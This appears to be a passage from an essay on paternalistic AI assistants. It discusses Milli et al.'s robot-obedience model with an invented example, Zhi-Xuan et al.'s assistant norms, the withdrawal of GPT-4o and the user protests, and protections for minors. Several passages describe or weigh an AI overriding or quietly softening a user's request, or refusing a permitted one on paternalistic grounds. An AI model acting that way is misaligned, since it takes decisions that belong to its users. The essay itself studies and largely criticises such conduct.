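Here s is the situation and a the action. φ lists the action's features, and θ says how much the person cares about each one. The person knows θ but sometimes gives the wrong order, with better orders being more likely than worse ones. The robot doesn't know θ, so it estimates θ from the orders it has received and then takes the action that scores best on that estimate. Its average gain over simply obeying is

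Δ = E[R(s, robot's action) − R(s, ordered action)]

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person, making the best use of past orders, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It will always obey only if the person always gives the best order. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain over simply obeying, though it learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

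For an invented example, suppose Dana cares equally about staying close to her sister and standing up for herself.

| | Closeness | Standing up for herself | Total value to Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle message | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Sharp message | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The sharp message is better for her. She asks for it 80% of the time, but the other 20% she loses her nerve and asks for the gentle one. A robot that has learned what she values always sends the sharp message. It gains 3 points whenever she asks for the gentle one, so Δ = 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

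Now suppose the robot's model includes closeness but omits standing up for oneself. The robot has learned from Dana's other requests that she values closeness, so it always sends the gentle message. It loses 3 points on the 80% of occasions when she was right, so Δ = −0.8 × 3 = −2.4, and she would have done better with a robot that obeyed her.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features. Robots missing some features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When robots had extra, irrelevant features instead, they obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the always-obedient robot. Misjudging how often people make mistakes did less damage. A robot that chose the value of θ that made the person's orders most likely would act the same way whatever error rate it assumed.

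They also suggest a safeguard in which the robot obeys for an initial period and checks, for each order, whether it would have followed that order if it had been the first it received. A robot whose model includes all the relevant features nearly always would. If it often wouldn't, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. In simulations with a ten-order trial period, this helped robots that were missing features and did no lasting harm to the others.

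The result gives some support to both sides. The 0.6 is what Dana could gain from an assistant that corrects her mistakes, and the −2.4 illustrates Mill's objection. A developer who leaves something important off a list of goods makes the same error as the second robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should lean towards obedience for now.

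Their robot can only obey or override, but an assistant can also talk. If it warns Dana that the sharp message may push her sister away, she can answer that she is tired of letting things go, and the assistant learns what its model was missing. The calculation also leaves out the insult, because Δ measures only how good the resulting action is. Someone who agrees with Shiffrin could accept the theorem and still object to a robot that was right every time.

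### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers stop trying to make a general-purpose assistant maximise a user's preferences. They would have it follow the norms of its role, and the same idea gives it no mandate to maximise the user's welfare either. We don't expect an interpreter to make our lives go as well as possible, but we do expect an accurate translation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several norms for a good assistant:

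- It doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that what they want in one setting holds in another.
- When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best.
- It respects the values behind a request, which can take priority over the request itself, and lets those values change without manipulating them.
- It respects other people. It might try to talk someone out of causing harm in anger, and might refuse to harm others directly.

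They argue that developers already do much of this without describing it that way. Raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, so their ratings reflect their view of good assistance more than what they want for themselves. Developers could make these standards explicit and let the people affected negotiate them. Different assistants could follow different standards, which would partly answer the argument from scale.

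For Dana, the norms favour disagreeing openly and then helping, perhaps after asking a question. They count against secretly softening the message, even if that would give her the best chance of making up with her sister, because managing her relationships isn't the assistant's job. This answers Shiffrin better than a penalty for steering would, because with a penalty, a large enough expected benefit could still outweigh the insult.

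Still, a role can have bad norms. Doctors long thought that hiding a grim diagnosis was part of caring for a patient. AI companies would also have a lot of power in any negotiation over what counts as good assistance. And the third norm could lead back to paternalism. An assistant might decline to write Dana's sharp message because it decides that her deeper value is her relationship with her sister. Dana therefore needs the final say on what her values are.

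Developers would also need evidence that following the norms is good for people. They could run trials to test whether users do better with open disagreement or with validation, and then adopt whichever norm works better. Developers would choose the norms partly for their effect on welfare, but the assistant could not break one just because it predicted a better result for Dana.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

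These arguments took on practical importance on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o without a transition period (Willison, 2025). Users protested, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return for paying users. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first days of the #Keep4o protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business. Another had named it Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A Reddit user quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression.

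Other users objected to losing the choice. One compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts, but they weren't significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. So the protesters had at least two complaints, that OpenAI had taken away something good and that it had made a decision that belonged to its users. A better replacement model would not have resolved the second complaint, which is close to Shiffrin's objection.

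But the removal doesn't fit Dworkin's definition well. Altman told Platformer that the company had assumed almost everyone would be happy with an upgrade and hadn't considered the relationships some users had formed with its models. The company misjudged what people wanted rather than trying to protect them from it. According to Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), Altman also called it a mistake to withdraw models so suddenly when people depended on them in their work.

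A change in September 2025 comes closer to paternalism. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how ChatGPT began to switch some sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This meets all three conditions if OpenAI did it for those users' sake and without their consent, and if replacing the model someone has picked counts as interference. OpenAI had also presented GPT-5 as an improvement because it reduced unhealthy emotional reliance.

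OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after announcing the decision on 29 January. It said that newer models offered more warmth and more control over style, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it wanted to focus on the models most people used. In the same notice, it promised fewer "preachy" responses and spoke of "treating adults like adults".

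Each side has a reasonable case. OpenAI had said in August that it would watch usage to decide how long to keep the model, and it did. No company can maintain every old product forever. But 15 days is hardly plenty of notice for someone whose work or emotional support depends on a model. The 0.1% figure probably includes free users, who couldn't select the model, and if so, it understates how many people wanted it. It also doesn't measure how much each user lost.

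Many of the users had tried both models, so they were well informed about which they preferred. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 30.6% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28.2% the lack of an equivalent. But the posts came from 6,270 accounts, a tiny and unusually committed fraction of ChatGPT's users. They are evidence of what these people valued, but not of whether the model was good for them.

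In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, and an AI judge scored the replies out of 10. Empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 and 8.83. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41), but more likely to give advice better left to professionals. Users may still have noticed a real difference, because GPT-5-mini is a small model, not the full GPT-5 that paying users complained about, and a general empathy score can't measure what someone missed about Rui.

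Some users still want GPT-4o back. In October 2026, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位, described a new proposal that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that others could run it. Users could then choose to keep using the model without OpenAI having to maintain the service, but OpenAI would permanently lose control of a model with known faults. Lai suggests less drastic measures, such as archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. OpenAI could offer these without deciding whether users' attachment to the model was good for them.

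### Minors and people in crisis

Soft paternalism has the most support when people may be unable to make a voluntary, informed choice. Mill put the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere with an adult, but on whoever opposes interfering with a child. Many people would also accept short-term measures to prevent suicide, including their own, because they know that depression can distort their judgement and later pass.

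Companies already treat minors differently from adults. Character.ai, which offers AI companions, banned users under 18 in October 2025 after lawsuits linked its chatbots to teenage suicides. OpenAI now predicts users' ages in most countries to identify those under 18. In one of Keeman and Keeman's scripted conversations, a minor gradually disclosed self-harm. GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for recognising the crisis in the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. If a teenager preferred GPT-4o because it felt less intrusive, that preference would be a poor reason to provide it.

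It is much harder to tell who needs protection. *Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 30,000 conversations, 100 would involve severe vulnerability, and the detector would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 598 of the other 29,900. So about 87% of the flagged conversations would not involve severe vulnerability, even though the detector classified about 98% of all conversations correctly.

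The first response therefore has to be acceptable to people who don't need it. Asking whether someone is safe, or mentioning a helpline, imposes little on an adult who is merely upset. Switching them to another model without telling them, or refusing to continue, imposes more and may drive away someone who does need help. As with the man at the bridge, the assistant can use the interruption to find out more. It can do more if the person describes a plan to hurt themselves, and return to the original request if the concern was mistaken.

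Some people in danger will say they are fine, and an assistant that believes them will sometimes be wrong. Most of us would rather it erred on the side of caution with a suicidal fifteen-year-old. But Dana is an adult who is furious with her sister, and once the assistant has told her what it thinks of the last paragraph, she should decide whether to send the message.
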